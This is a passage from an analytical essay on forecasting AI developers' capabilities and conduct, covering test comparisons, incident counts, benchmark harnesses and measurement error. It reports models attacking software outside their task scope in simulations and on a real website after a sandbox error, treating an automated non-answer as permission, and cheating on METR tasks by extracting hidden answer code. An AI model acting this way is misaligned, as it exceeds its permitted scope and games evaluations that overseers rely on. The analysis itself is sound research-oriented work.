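Another AISI comparison from July 2026 put the two companies in the opposite order. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of cyber test runs and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). AISI defined cheating broadly, as any forbidden or out-of-scope action, and the Anthropic model was an earlier one. A forecaster comparing how well the two companies' models behave would have reached opposite conclusions from the two tests.

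Two models from the same company can differ just as much. In September, AISI tested OpenAI models in a simulation with no connection to real systems. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. Help Net Security does not give the number of runs. The percentages for Astra and Sol would match 14 and 3 completed attacks in 48 runs each, although other numbers are possible. With 48 runs each, the 23-point difference between them would have a margin of error of about 15 points.

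Both models are OpenAI's, so comparing them doesn't show how OpenAI differs from other developers. It does show that a company's last model can be a poor guide to its next. A forecast that assumed Astra would behave like GPT-5.6 Sol would have been 23 points too low.

Completed attacks also depend on skill. If both models had tried to attack in 40% of runs, with GPT-5.6 Sol succeeding in 16% of its attempts and Astra in 73%, the results would have been almost the same as AISI's. But Astra also carried out attack activities more often overall, so skill probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

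OpenAI's own tests nevertheless favour Astra:

| Behaviour | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a restriction | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked test infrastructure outside its task | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused a harmful outcome in simulated office work | OpenAI | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Completed a simulated attack outside its task | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The results can all be correct, because the tests put the models in different situations. In AISI's simulation, Astra often asked for permission to attack. An automated reply left the decision to Astra, which sometimes treated that as approval. The other two models never asked. OpenAI warns that a rate of zero in its infrastructure test, which used only two planted targets, is limited evidence about other tasks. AISI warns that models may behave differently when they notice signs that they are in a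 simulation. A forecast of a developer's conduct therefore has to specify the situation as precisely as a capability forecast specifies the benchmark.

### One contractor, several developers

Incidents at several developers can have a common cause unrelated to compute. In July 2026, Irregular told OpenAI about an incident in tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. A setup error gave the models internet access, and the fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website. One model broke into the real site, apparently treating it as part of the exercise. Irregular also told OpenAI about related incidents with other labs' models in the same testing environment.

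Anthropic disclosed four incidents with a similar cause. In all four, Claude was in an evaluation built by one partner, Irregular, and had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access. Google and Meta have also used Irregular's tests, including CyScenarioBench, so an error at one contractor can affect most of the leading developers at once.

Combining developers' risks into an industry forecast requires knowing whether those risks share a cause. Suppose four developers each have a 20% chance of an incident this year. If the causes are independent, the chance that all four have one is 0.16%. If the only possible cause is an error at a shared contractor that would affect all four, the chance is 20%. Each developer's forecast is the same in both cases, but in the second, information about the contractor would improve it more than information about the developer.

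Once someone fixes such an error, the past incidents it caused are also a poor guide to the future. Irregular paused its tests and added safeguards, and AISI ran the Zero Energy tests with the internet switched off. Changes like these could sharply reduce a developer's incident rate even if its models behaved as before.

### Four incidents against one

One way to compare developers' risk is to compare their public incident counts. Anthropic disclosed four incidents from the misconfigured tests, and OpenAI disclosed one. Suppose for now that both companies ran the same number of similar tests, that the incidents were independent, and that every incident became public. We can then ask how large the ratio R between the companies' underlying incident rates could be.

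If Anthropic's incident rate is R times OpenAI's, the chance that any given incident is Anthropic's is R / (1 + R). If R were 1, this chance would be one half, and Anthropic would have at least four of the five incidents 19% of the time. If R were 0.4, it would have at least four about 2.5% of the time. If R were about 200, it would have four or fewer 2.5% of the time. The 95% interval for R therefore runs from about 0.4 to about 200, so Anthropic's rate could be less than half of OpenAI's or many times higher.

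More incidents would narrow the range. With 20 against 5, which is the same proportion, the interval would run from about 1.5 to 14.

The small counts are still useful if the forecaster combines them with the average across developers. Suppose she expects developers to have 2.5 incidents a year on average and thinks their true rates typically differ from this by about 60%. A standard calculation then gives that average and the new count equal weight. She would forecast about 3.3 incidents for the first developer and 1.8 for the second, a ratio of less than 2, although the first developer's count was 4 times the second's.

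The companies probably ran different numbers of tests. If Anthropic had run four times as many as a company with one incident, its four incidents would mean the same rate per test.

Developers also differ in how they detect incidents. Anthropic scanned its records for signs of internet access and used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. In other cases, the public learned about an incident from someone other than the developer. The AI platform Hugging Face disclosed a break-in in July before OpenAI confirmed that its agents were responsible, and in September Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the Medicare statistics portal. If two companies each had five incidents, but one detected and disclosed 80% of them and the other 20%, the public would see four incidents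 at the first and one at the second, and the more careful company would look more dangerous.

The number of incidents also depends on how one incident is defined. AISI's July test produced 19 actions in 10 runs, but the AI Incident Database's *Supply chains* lists them all, for both developers, as a single incident. The ratio between Anthropic and OpenAI is 17 to 2 if a forecaster counts actions, 9 to 1 if she counts runs, and 1 to 1 if she counts database entries. The OECD's monitor is broader and includes *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), an entry about the launch of a model.

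AISI's figures are more useful than most incident counts because AISI published how many runs each of the two models had. For a similar comparison of developers' own incidents, each company would have to publish how many of its agent runs had internet access, how many of those it checked, and what it counted as an incident.

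## Too few releases and uncertain measurements

A leading developer releases only a few flagship models a year, so its usual distance from the common trend would be hard to estimate even if every score were exact. If its models vary by 3 points from one release to the next, a forecaster needs nine releases to clearly distinguish a lasting 2-point lead from no lead. At one flagship every four months, that takes almost three years. By then the developer will probably have changed its training methods, staff and supply of chips, so the lead may be gone.

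The scores and compute estimates are both inexact. Some errors are random and average out over many releases. Others shift all of one developer's results in the same direction, and so look just like a real difference between developers.

### How precise the efficiency estimates are

Mertens and colleagues use a regression to estimate each developer's efficiency after allowing for compute and release period. OpenAI's estimated effect is 0.805 with a standard error of 0.692, which gives a 95% range of 0.805 ± 1.96 × 0.692, or −0.55 to 2.16. Dividing by the slope of 0.789 and raising 10 to the result gives a compute factor of about 10, with a range from 0.2 to about 550. OpenAI could therefore need anywhere from five times as much compute as a typical small developer to less than a five-hundredth as much to reach the same score. The table repeats the calculation for other developers. All the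 compute-factor ranges ignore uncertainty in the slope.

| Developer | Compute factor relative to small developers | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 60 | 37–99 |
| xAI | 13 | 0.2–950 |
| OpenAI | 10 | 0.2–550 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 0.2–380 |
| Google | 6 | 2–19 |
| Meta | 5 | 1–23 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 0.6–8 |

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have the widest ranges. The researchers' main test for giving a developer a separate effect was that it had more than three models, at least one of them scoring above 30%. OpenAI failed this test, but the researchers included it because its models are well known. GPT-4.5 scored far above 30%, so OpenAI appears to have failed because it has at most three models in the data.

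The three companies also use far more compute than the small developers in the comparison, so their effects depend heavily on the slope. If OpenAI's models used a thousand times as much compute as the small developers', an error of one standard error (0.192) in the slope would shift OpenAI's effect by 3 × 0.192, or 0.58. That would account for most of the uncertainty in OpenAI's effect. The same error would shift Anthropic's and xAI's effects in the same direction, so the gaps between the three companies are probably less uncertain than the ranges suggest.

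The ranges are too narrow in another respect. Mertens and colleagues calculated standard errors that allow for similarities among models from the same developer. But because the regression also fits each major developer's average exactly, these standard errors omit most of the chance variation in that developer's own models. Individual models typically differ from their developer's average by about 0.50 in log-odds, so an average of three models is uncertain by about 0.29 for this reason alone. Including this uncertainty would widen OpenAI's range to roughly 0.14–760. Microsoft's range may be narrow for the same reason.

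The choice of slope can matter even more. Microsoft's effect of 1.407 gives a compute factor of about 60 at the full-sample slope of 0.789, but about 1,000 at 0.467, the slope for larger models. The second figure is only an illustration, because it combines an effect from all 809 models with a slope from 61 of them. Still, 0.467 falls within the 95% range for the full-sample slope, which runs from about 0.41 to 1.17. A forecaster predicting a score can avoid part of this problem by leaving the developer effect in log-odds rather than converting it into a multiple of compute.

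### Compute figures that outsiders have to guess

Recent models from closed developers often have no public estimate of training compute. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined public records for 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026. He found no compute estimate for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every closed release from 2026 in his sample. All 35 open-weight systems had a compute estimate, but none had a METR time horizon. Only seven systems had both a compute estimate and a time horizon, too few to separate the effects of compute, algorithms and developer.

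Costa set out to forecast AI milestones but switched to an audit when the data would not support a forecast. In his single-author preprint, he lists affiliations with two companies, AIx4All and HCLTech, and two research institutes, and declares no external funding and no financial interest in the organisations he discusses. He chose the systems himself, partly for the planned forecast, so his percentages describe his sample and not the whole industry. He published the tables behind his counts, which makes them easier to trust than his broader recommendations.

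If outsiders guess the missing figures, their errors can create false differences between developers. Suppose two equally efficient companies each train a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and get the same score. Outsiders estimate the first company's compute correctly but estimate the second's at 3 × 10²⁵. The second company now appears to have matched its competitor with a third of the compute, so a regression would estimate that it is three times as efficient. At a slope of 0.789, that is an effect of 0.38, almost half of OpenAI's estimated effect.

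Such errors probably do not average out across a company's models, because an outsider who underestimates the size of its data centres, or overestimates how long it trains its models, is likely to make the same mistake about the next model. Mertens and colleagues knew of only one source for the compute of large proprietary models, the website LifeArchitect.ai, and they acknowledge that its estimates are very uncertain. In one check they left those models out, but this does not show whether the estimates for the closed developers were right, because it removes most of the evidence about them.

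Even random errors in compute estimates bias the regression. They spread the models out along the compute axis without changing their scores, which makes the fitted slope too shallow. The regression then underestimates how much compute contributes to the scores of the developers that use the most, so those developers look more efficient than they are.

### More compute or a later date

Compute has also grown steadily, so it is hard to tell whether a newer model is better because it used more compute or because it came later and used better algorithms. Suppose compute grows fourfold a year across the industry. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.8 to a model's log-odds and better algorithms add 0.3 a year, log-odds rise by 0.78 a year. They rise by the same amount if a tenfold increase in compute adds only 0.5 and better algorithms add 0.48 a year.

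Both explanations fit a typical developer equally well, but they give different predictions for one with a tenth of the usual compute. The first predicts that it will be 0.8 behind, and the second predicts 0.5. If the first is true and a researcher adopts the second, the developer will appear to be 0.3 worse than its compute justifies. At the researcher's slope, it will seem to need four times as much compute as other developers to reach the same score, although its methods are just as good.

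Published estimates of how much progress comes from compute and how much from better algorithms are uncertain. Ho and colleagues used a simple regression on compute and release date and estimated that better algorithms reduced the compute needed for a given capability about 20-fold a year, with a 95% range from 7 to 40. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) used METR's time horizons instead and estimated an efficiency gain of about 3.5-fold a year, with a range from about 2 to 37.

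Some algorithmic improvements may also work better at larger scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two such improvements could account for most of the algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023. The first replaced an older network design, the LSTM, with the transformer, and the second balanced model size and training data better. The estimate relies on extrapolating from smaller experiments. If it is right, a company with more compute would gain more from the same published methods and could seem to have a secret advantage.

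Developers also decide how much compute to use after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that this can bias estimates of algorithmic efficiency in either direction. If a company uses more compute for a training run because its new method looks promising, a regression attributes part of the method's benefit to compute. If better methods let a company stay ahead with a smaller run, the regression underestimates the effect of compute and overestimates the effect of algorithms.

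Whitfill simulated both cases using the training-data sizes and dates of real models, with the true rate of algorithmic progress set at 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the unobserved quality of a model's methods had a correlation of 0.5 with the size of its training data, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much he assumed the quality of methods varies, and he advises against taking them too seriously.

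His simulation concerns progress over time, but the same problem affects comparisons of developers. Giving each developer its own term in the regression removes lasting differences between them, but a company can still use its largest runs for its most promising methods, which makes the estimated slope for compute too steep. If the slope is 0.2 too steep, a developer with a hundred times its competitor's compute will look 0.4 worse in log-odds than it should. That is enough to hide a real advantage as large as the threefold one in the earlier example.

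### One model, 62.7% or 99.9%

Test conditions can change a score by more than the gap between developers. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goal the model has to work out by playing. The harness, the software that connects the model to the game, determines how much the model can remember from one move to the next. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

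With the Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories instead of losing them. These features affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. With reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 percentage points higher than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness.

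ARC Prize treats the two scores as measuring different things. The Standard harness compares models under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter tests a model with the tools its developer designed for it. A forecaster can use either score but should not mix them. After Astra's launch, many people compared its 99.9% on the Provider Adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness, a difference of 92 points. On the Standard harness alone, the improvement was 55 points. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW made the same comparison in its launch coverage.

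OpenAI had complained about the official harness before Astra's release. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness preserved the model's reasoning and condensed its history. OpenAI has an interest in conditions that favour its models, but the improvement does not seem limited to them. Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, claims to have reached 99.95% with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, compared with an official score of 30.16%. Strands was testing its own product, so its result is weaker evidence than ARC Prize's tests.

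If these scores are roughly right, a forecaster could find very different gaps between OpenAI and Anthropic depending on which harness each model uses. Astra leads Opus 5 by about 33 points if both use the Standard harness and by 70 if only Astra gets the better harness. If only Opus 5 gets a better harness, it leads by 37. When both do, their scores are nearly identical, partly because both are close to the maximum.

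Log-odds comparisons are also unreliable when scores are this close to 100%. In the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 98.4% at medium reasoning and 99.9% at high reasoning. The difference is 1.5 percentage points but 2.8 in log-odds, which is larger than the 2.5 gap between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5 on MMLU-Pro. At the next higher setting, Astra scored 98.4% again, so much of the apparent difference is probably noise.

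### Eleven hours or more than 270

The rules for counting a success can matter just as much. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it also calculated the results two other ways.

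| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. At 11.3 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. At over 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both, so which company leads depends on how cheating is treated. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. That is more than four and a half doublings, or about a year and a half of progress if the time horizon doubles every four months.

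Counting cheating as failure is a reasonable convention, but the resulting scores don't measure capability alone. A model that cheats on a task gets no credit, even if it could have solved the task without cheating. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat, so the wording could lower one company's scores more than another's.

METR believed that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, partly because of benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term industry trend. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

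Replacing a benchmark can also change the gaps between developers. Costa compared seven models on two versions of METR's tests and found that one doubling of the time horizon on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. A developer whose model had four times its competitor's time horizon on the old version would therefore have about 5.3 times on the new one, even though neither model had changed. With only seven models in common, small distortions are almost impossible to detect. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% distortion would take 23 to 31 models tested on both versions.

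METR changed its tests again in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models did worse on tasks that required judgement than on coding. The full title of the accompanying post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". A developer that has concentrated on coding could do worse relative to other developers on the new tests simply because coding makes up less of them.

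Many researchers also depend on METR for their data. METR supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results (73%) in Costa's audit. Those results cover many models but share tasks, software and scoring rules, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent testers' results.

### Scores that companies report themselves

When a model launches, most of the available scores come from the company that made it. The programmer Simon Willison observed that Astra seemed to beat Anthropic's Fable on most of the benchmarks OpenAI reported, but Fable 5 did not yet have a published result on ARC-AGI-3. A forecaster using only the published comparisons could not have known whether Astra's most impressive result, its ARC-AGI-3 score, also put it ahead of Anthropic.

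The choice of benchmarks can create an apparent lead by itself. Suppose a company tests its model on ten equally difficult benchmarks, and each result has a random error of about 3 points. If the company publishes only the five best results, the model will appear about 2.2 points too strong. The bias will recur with every release if the company always chooses this way.

Self-reported scores affect the efficiency estimates too. Mertens and colleagues took the scores of 87 models from a leaderboard that includes some results reported by developers. If generous test conditions raised a company's scores from 80% to 84%, their log-odds would rise by 0.27, which in the regression is equivalent to using 2.2 times as much compute.

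Companies have also begun to publish data on how well their models perform real work, but these figures can change with the mix of tasks. OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. The agents succeed at 79% of jobs that involve monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involve writing code for running and serving models. If staff moved from an even split between these two jobs to 70% monitoring, the combined success rate would rise from 52% to 63% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate.

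The same report gives a growth rate of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the ECI, compared with Epoch's 14 points a year since late 2024. The two figures come from different versions of the index and cover different periods, and OpenAI's describes frontier models in general, so they don't show that OpenAI is improving 17% faster than the industry. Comparable data from competitors are also scarce. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, prefers workplace data to benchmarks but uses little from Anthropic because the company has published less detail than OpenAI.

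### Models missing from the public record

Developers also choose which models to release publicly and when. In April 2026, a dataset limited to generally available models would have left out Claude Mythos Preview, which only selected partners could use, and listed Claude Opus 4.7 as Anthropic's best model. Anthropic would then have appeared 1.0 point above its earlier trend instead of 5.8. Measuring the included models more accurately would not have corrected this error.

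OpenAI abandoned the planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. If the model was more capable than GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI can build more capable models than its public releases show. The public releases may also make OpenAI's models look better behaved than they are, because a model that behaves badly in internal tests is less likely to be released. This caution benefits customers, which matters for a forecast of harm to them, but a forecast of accidents inside the company may depend most on the model OpenAI withheld.

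Including unreleased models can change the estimated rate of progress. After nearly three months of work inside Anthropic, METR estimated that, on Anthropic's own index, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had reported a ratio of 1.7 for its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes the difference to newer models that METR included and Anthropic had not yet released. thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single jump at Mythos Preview could explain the results for the public models alone, but not those for the internal models.

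Outsiders can't easily check that argument. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, saying it could help competitors, and METR acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgement more than they should. The two estimates are also compatible, since 1.7 lies well within METR's range.

Selective release can produce a lead even if a developer's methods are ordinary. Suppose the scores of its training runs are normally distributed around the common trend with a standard deviation of 3 points, and it releases only the models that score above the trend. Its public models will average 2.4 points above the trend. A forecaster can use that lead to predict the developer's next public model as long as the release policy stays the same. But the lead isn't evidence of better research, and it gives no reason to expect a similar lead in the models that staff use internally.

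The choice of release date has a similar effect. If the industry gains 14 points a year and a company holds a finished model for two months, the model falls 2.3 points relative to the trend before its release. Anthropic's staff already had an early version of Mythos Preview six weeks before the announcement. If that version was equally capable, the model's lead over the old trend would have been about 1.6 points larger when measured from that earlier date.

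### Shrinking a lead toward the trend

A forecaster can reduce the damage from random errors by using only part of a developer's observed lead. Statisticians call this shrinkage, or partial pooling, and Cai and colleagues applied it to model families. For a developer's average lead over the common trend, the formula is

share of the lead to keep = s² / (s² + v² / n)

Here s is the typical size of the lasting differences between developers, v is the random variation from one release to the next, and n is the number of releases. Suppose s is 2 points and v is 3 points. After one release 5 points above the trend, the forecaster keeps 4 / (4 + 9), or 31%, of that gap and predicts that the next model will be about 1.5 points above the trend. If four releases average 5 points above the trend, she keeps 64% of the gap and predicts 3.2 points above.

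The table compares this method with ignoring the developer and with using its full average. The last three columns give the typical error in points for the next release, assuming the forecaster knows the common trend exactly.

| Releases so far | Value of a 5-point lead | Ignoring the developer | Using the full average | Using part of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 3.61 | 4.24 | 3.43 |
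| 4 | 3.2 | 3.61 | 3.35 | 3.23 |
| 10 | 4.1 | 3.61 | 3.15 | 3.12 |

After one release, a forecast that uses the developer's full lead over the industry trend is less accurate than one that ignores the developer. Using only part of the lead reduces the error by 5%, and by 10% after four releases. The gains are modest because most of the remaining error comes from variation in the next release, which data on past models cannot remove.

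The method needs a good estimate of s, which is hard to get with so few leading developers. Even if a forecaster knew the lasting offsets of five developers exactly, and their spread was 2 points, the spread among developers in general could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 5.7 points. Depending on the true spread, she would expect between 0.7 and 3.9 points of a 5-point lead after one release to last. In practice, she has to estimate the offsets too, so the range should be wider.

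Related releases also provide less information than independent ones, because models that share a training recipe may all benefit from the same lucky choice. If the random deviations of four such models have a correlation of 0.5, their average 5-point lead justifies forecasting a lead of 2.1 points, compared with 3.2 points if the deviations were independent. Counting every version of a flagship as a separate release would therefore make the forecaster too confident.

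The average of the leading developers is a better target for shrinkage than the frontier line, which is too high for most of them. For a company with unusually little compute, the level its compute implies may be better still, if the compute estimate is reliable.

Shrinkage protects much less against errors that affect all of a developer's releases. Suppose favourable test conditions always add 2 points to a company's scores. The forecaster keeps 0.6 points of this false lead after one release and 1.6 after ten, because shrinkage discounts a difference less when more releases show it. Correcting the error requires better measurements, such as testing every company's models under the same conditions.

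## Developers who copy one another

Better measurements and more releases would solve many of these problems, but they would not show where an improvement began. If Google adopts a method that OpenAI developed, both companies' scores rise, which looks like industry progress even though one company started it.

The forecasting model used so far splits each score into the common trend and a deviation specific to the developer. If the deviations are nearly independent, researchers can estimate the trend by averaging across developers, because the deviations mostly cancel. With typical deviations of 3 points, the average of five independent developers is off by about 1.3 points and the average of 50 by about 0.4. If the deviations have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, these errors rise to about 2.3 and 2.1 points, because adding more developers does not cancel the part of the deviations that they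 share.

Developers' progress is linked in several ways. They buy chips from the same few suppliers, so a shortage holds several of them back at once. Improvements can also spread from one company to another when researchers change employers, when engineers read competitors' papers and try their products, and when a company trains its model on the answers of a competitor's model, a technique called distillation.

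### One discovery among five developers

Suppose five developers are equally capable. On 1 January, one of them discovers a training method that adds 6 points to its score. The other four adopt the method on 1 July and also gain 6 points. None of the five makes any other progress. A researcher who has only yearly averages records a gain of 6 points for the discoverer and 3 for each of the others, which had the extra points for half the year. The average gain is (6 + 4 × 3) / 5, or 3.6 points.

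| Yearly average, in points above the start | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Discoverer | 6 | 6 |
| Each of the other four | 3 | 6 |
| Shared progress | 3.6 | 6 |
| Discoverer's developer effect | 2.4 | 0 |

In the second year, the researcher finds 6 points of shared progress and no developer effect. This describes the scores correctly, and the copied gain is part of the common trend as defined here. But the second year's figures don't show that all 6 points began at one company.

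Monthly scores would show one developer improving in January and four in July whether the four had copied the first or all five had learned the method from a published paper and the first had used it six months sooner. Suppose the first developer had been three months late. If the other four were copying it, they would have been three months late too, and the average gain in the first year would have fallen from 3.6 points to 2.1. If they were working from the paper, they would still have improved in July, and the average gain would have fallen only to 3.3.

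Copying can also erase a company's lead. Suppose a company is 6 points ahead of its competitors and the lead is gone six months later. The company's high score may have been luck, and it fell back while its competitors' scores stayed the same, or the competitors may have copied its method and gained 6 points each. A forecaster who knows only that such leads usually vanish will predict the ranking equally well in both cases, but her forecasts of the competitors' scores could be 6 points too low if they copied.

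A researcher might look for copying by testing whether one developer's gains predict the others' later gains, which requires her to choose a delay. Allison (2022), in *Getting the Lags Right*, describes research showing that a common type of regression for repeated observations can be very misleading if it assumes the wrong delay. In the example, if she used yearly data and assumed a one-year delay, she would connect the discovery only with the competitors' 3-point rise in the second year and treat their 3-point rise in the first year as a coincidence or common progress.

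### The reflection problem

Social scientists face the same difficulty when they ask whether teenagers in a school behave alike because they influence one another or because they have similar backgrounds and teachers. Manski named it the reflection problem in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1993). In a later lecture, *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (2006), he explained the name with the example of a person and a mirror image, which move at almost the same time. An observer who knows nothing about mirrors can't tell whether the person moves the image, the image moves the person, or something else moves both. Watching for longer doesn't help, because the observer needs to know something about optics and people.

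Manski separates statistical problems, which come from having too few observations, from identification problems, which would remain even with unlimited observations. The small number of flagship releases is a statistical problem. Determining whether developers are copying one another or responding to a common cause is an identification problem, so researchers can solve it only with other kinds of evidence or with assumptions.

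A little algebra, simplified from Manski's 1991 working paper of the same title, shows why. Suppose each developer's yearly gain is the sum of g, which comes from its own work and resources, and a fraction β of the average gain of the group, which it picks up from the others. If m is the average gain, then

m = g + β × m, so m = g / (1 − β)

An industry that gains 14 points a year could have β = 0 and g = 14, with no copying, or β = 0.5 and g = 7, with half of each developer's progress coming from the others. Both cases produce the same average scores. However, if a chip shortage cut every developer's own contribution by 1 point a year, the industry's annual gain would fall by 1 point without copying and by 2 points with it, because each developer would also have less to learn from the rest.

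Manski also found that researchers can't infer from behaviour alone whether any influence exists unless they already know who might influence whom. To study AI developers, they would need other evidence of whether xAI, for example, follows OpenAI, the leading companies as a group, or nobody.

### Reasoning models as one company's advance or a common one

The spread of reasoning models is the clearest real example of developers copying one another. OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on 12 September 2024 and the full o1 on 17 December. In data from Epoch AI, the first competing reasoning models are DeepSeek-R1 on 20 January 2025, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking a day later and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February. Epoch's table leaves out some preview versions, so a few competitors released theirs slightly earlier than these dates.

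The next table shows how long after the releases of OpenAI's o1-mini and o1 each developer released a model that scored higher on the ECI. o1-mini scored 136.6 and o1 scored 142.7.

| Developer | Months to pass o1-mini | Months to pass o1 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 4.3 | 9.4 |
| Anthropic | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Google DeepMind | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| xAI | 6.9 | 6.7 |
| Alibaba | 7.5 | 7.2 |
| Meta | 18.8 | 15.7 |

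Passing o1 is better evidence than passing o1-mini that a company had mastered the new method. O1-mini scored only about 4 points above Epoch's line for non-reasoning models. At 6 points a year, that line would have reached o1-mini's score by about the end of April 2025, but it would not have reached o1's until spring 2026. The exact times companies took to pass o1 are sensitive to the threshold, though. If it were one point below o1's score, Anthropic would have passed it after 2.3 months instead of 5.1, and DeepSeek after 5.3 instead of 9.4.

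One reading is that this was OpenAI's advance, and that today's industry trend began as one developer's deviation from the old trend. OpenAI had the only reasoning models in Epoch's data for four months, and every competitor could see from their release that letting a model work through a problem at length could raise its scores. Competitors followed over the next few months, and the frontier has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

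Alternatively, several companies may already have been working toward the same advance. DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic released their models within five weeks of one another, although they might also have done so if all three had started work when o1 came out. Frontier developers were generally putting more effort into reinforcement learning at the time. The ECI also accelerated in April 2024, five months before o1, although Epoch AI dates a similar acceleration in METR's time horizons to October. If progress really sped up in April, o1 can't have been the cause. But the April date is weak evidence, because a fitted line that bends without a break can match a sudden jump only by steepening before it.

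In such cases, Manski recommends first working out what the data establish without assumptions, usually a range, and then seeing how far each assumption narrows it. On 31 March 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro set a record of 144.6. If Google would have built the same model without o1, OpenAI's work made no difference to the frontier that day. If every competitor would have stayed on the non-reasoning line without o1, the frontier would have been at about 136. OpenAI's contribution was therefore between zero and 8.5 points.

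The scores can't narrow that range, but knowledge of how companies build models might. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro six and a half months after OpenAI released o1-preview. If a reasoning model of that quality takes a year to develop, Google must have started before o1-preview came out, and the answer is closer to zero, though Google could still have learned from o1 during development.

### How one company can move an average

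Economists used to assume that the successes and failures of individual firms cancel out in national output. If a million firms of equal size each vary by 12% a year, independently of one another, their total varies by only 0.012%. Gabaix (2011), in *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, points out that firms are far from equal in size. In 2000, for example, Nokia alone contributed 1.6 percentage points to the growth of Finland's economy. For independent firms with equal volatility,

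variation of the total = variation of one firm × √(sum of squared shares)

A firm's share is its sales divided by national output. The square root of the sum of the squared shares was about 5.3% for the United States in 2008, so firms' individual movements make national output vary by 0.63% a year, about fifty times as much as if all firms were the same size. Gabaix estimates that the individual movements of the 100 largest US firms explain about a third of the variation in output growth. He considers this result provisional because he could not be sure he had removed every common cause from the firms' movements.

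The AI industry is much more concentrated. With five equally important developers, the square root is 0.45, so independent deviations of 3 points move the average by 1.3 points. Individual deviations affect the frontier even more because it depends on whichever developer is best. If the deviations follow a bell curve, the best of the five typically varies by 2.0 points. In the earlier example, the discovery raises the average of the five developers by 1.2 points in January but raises the frontier by 6. The same discovery at a company 6 points behind would not raise the frontier.

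In Epoch's data, this exposure appears to have grown. OpenAI set four of the ten records on the non-reasoning line, and Anthropic and Google set three each. OpenAI has set most of the records since. Without OpenAI's models, and with all others unchanged, the public frontier on 1 May 2026 would have been Claude Opus 4.7 at 155.9, almost 6 points below GPT-5.5 Pro. Once Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, removing OpenAI's models would no longer have changed the frontier. But if competitors learned from OpenAI's models, their scores would also have been lower without those models.

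Gabaix also describes an economy in which firms respond to one another's fortunes through supply and demand:

growth of firm i = a × (own shock of i) + b × f

Here f is the sum of all the firms' own shocks, weighted by size, though it looks like a common factor. With realistic numbers, over 90% of the variation in output comes from firms moving together, even though every shock began at a single firm. So even if one principal component accounts for nearly all the variation in AI scores, all of that variation could have started at individual companies.

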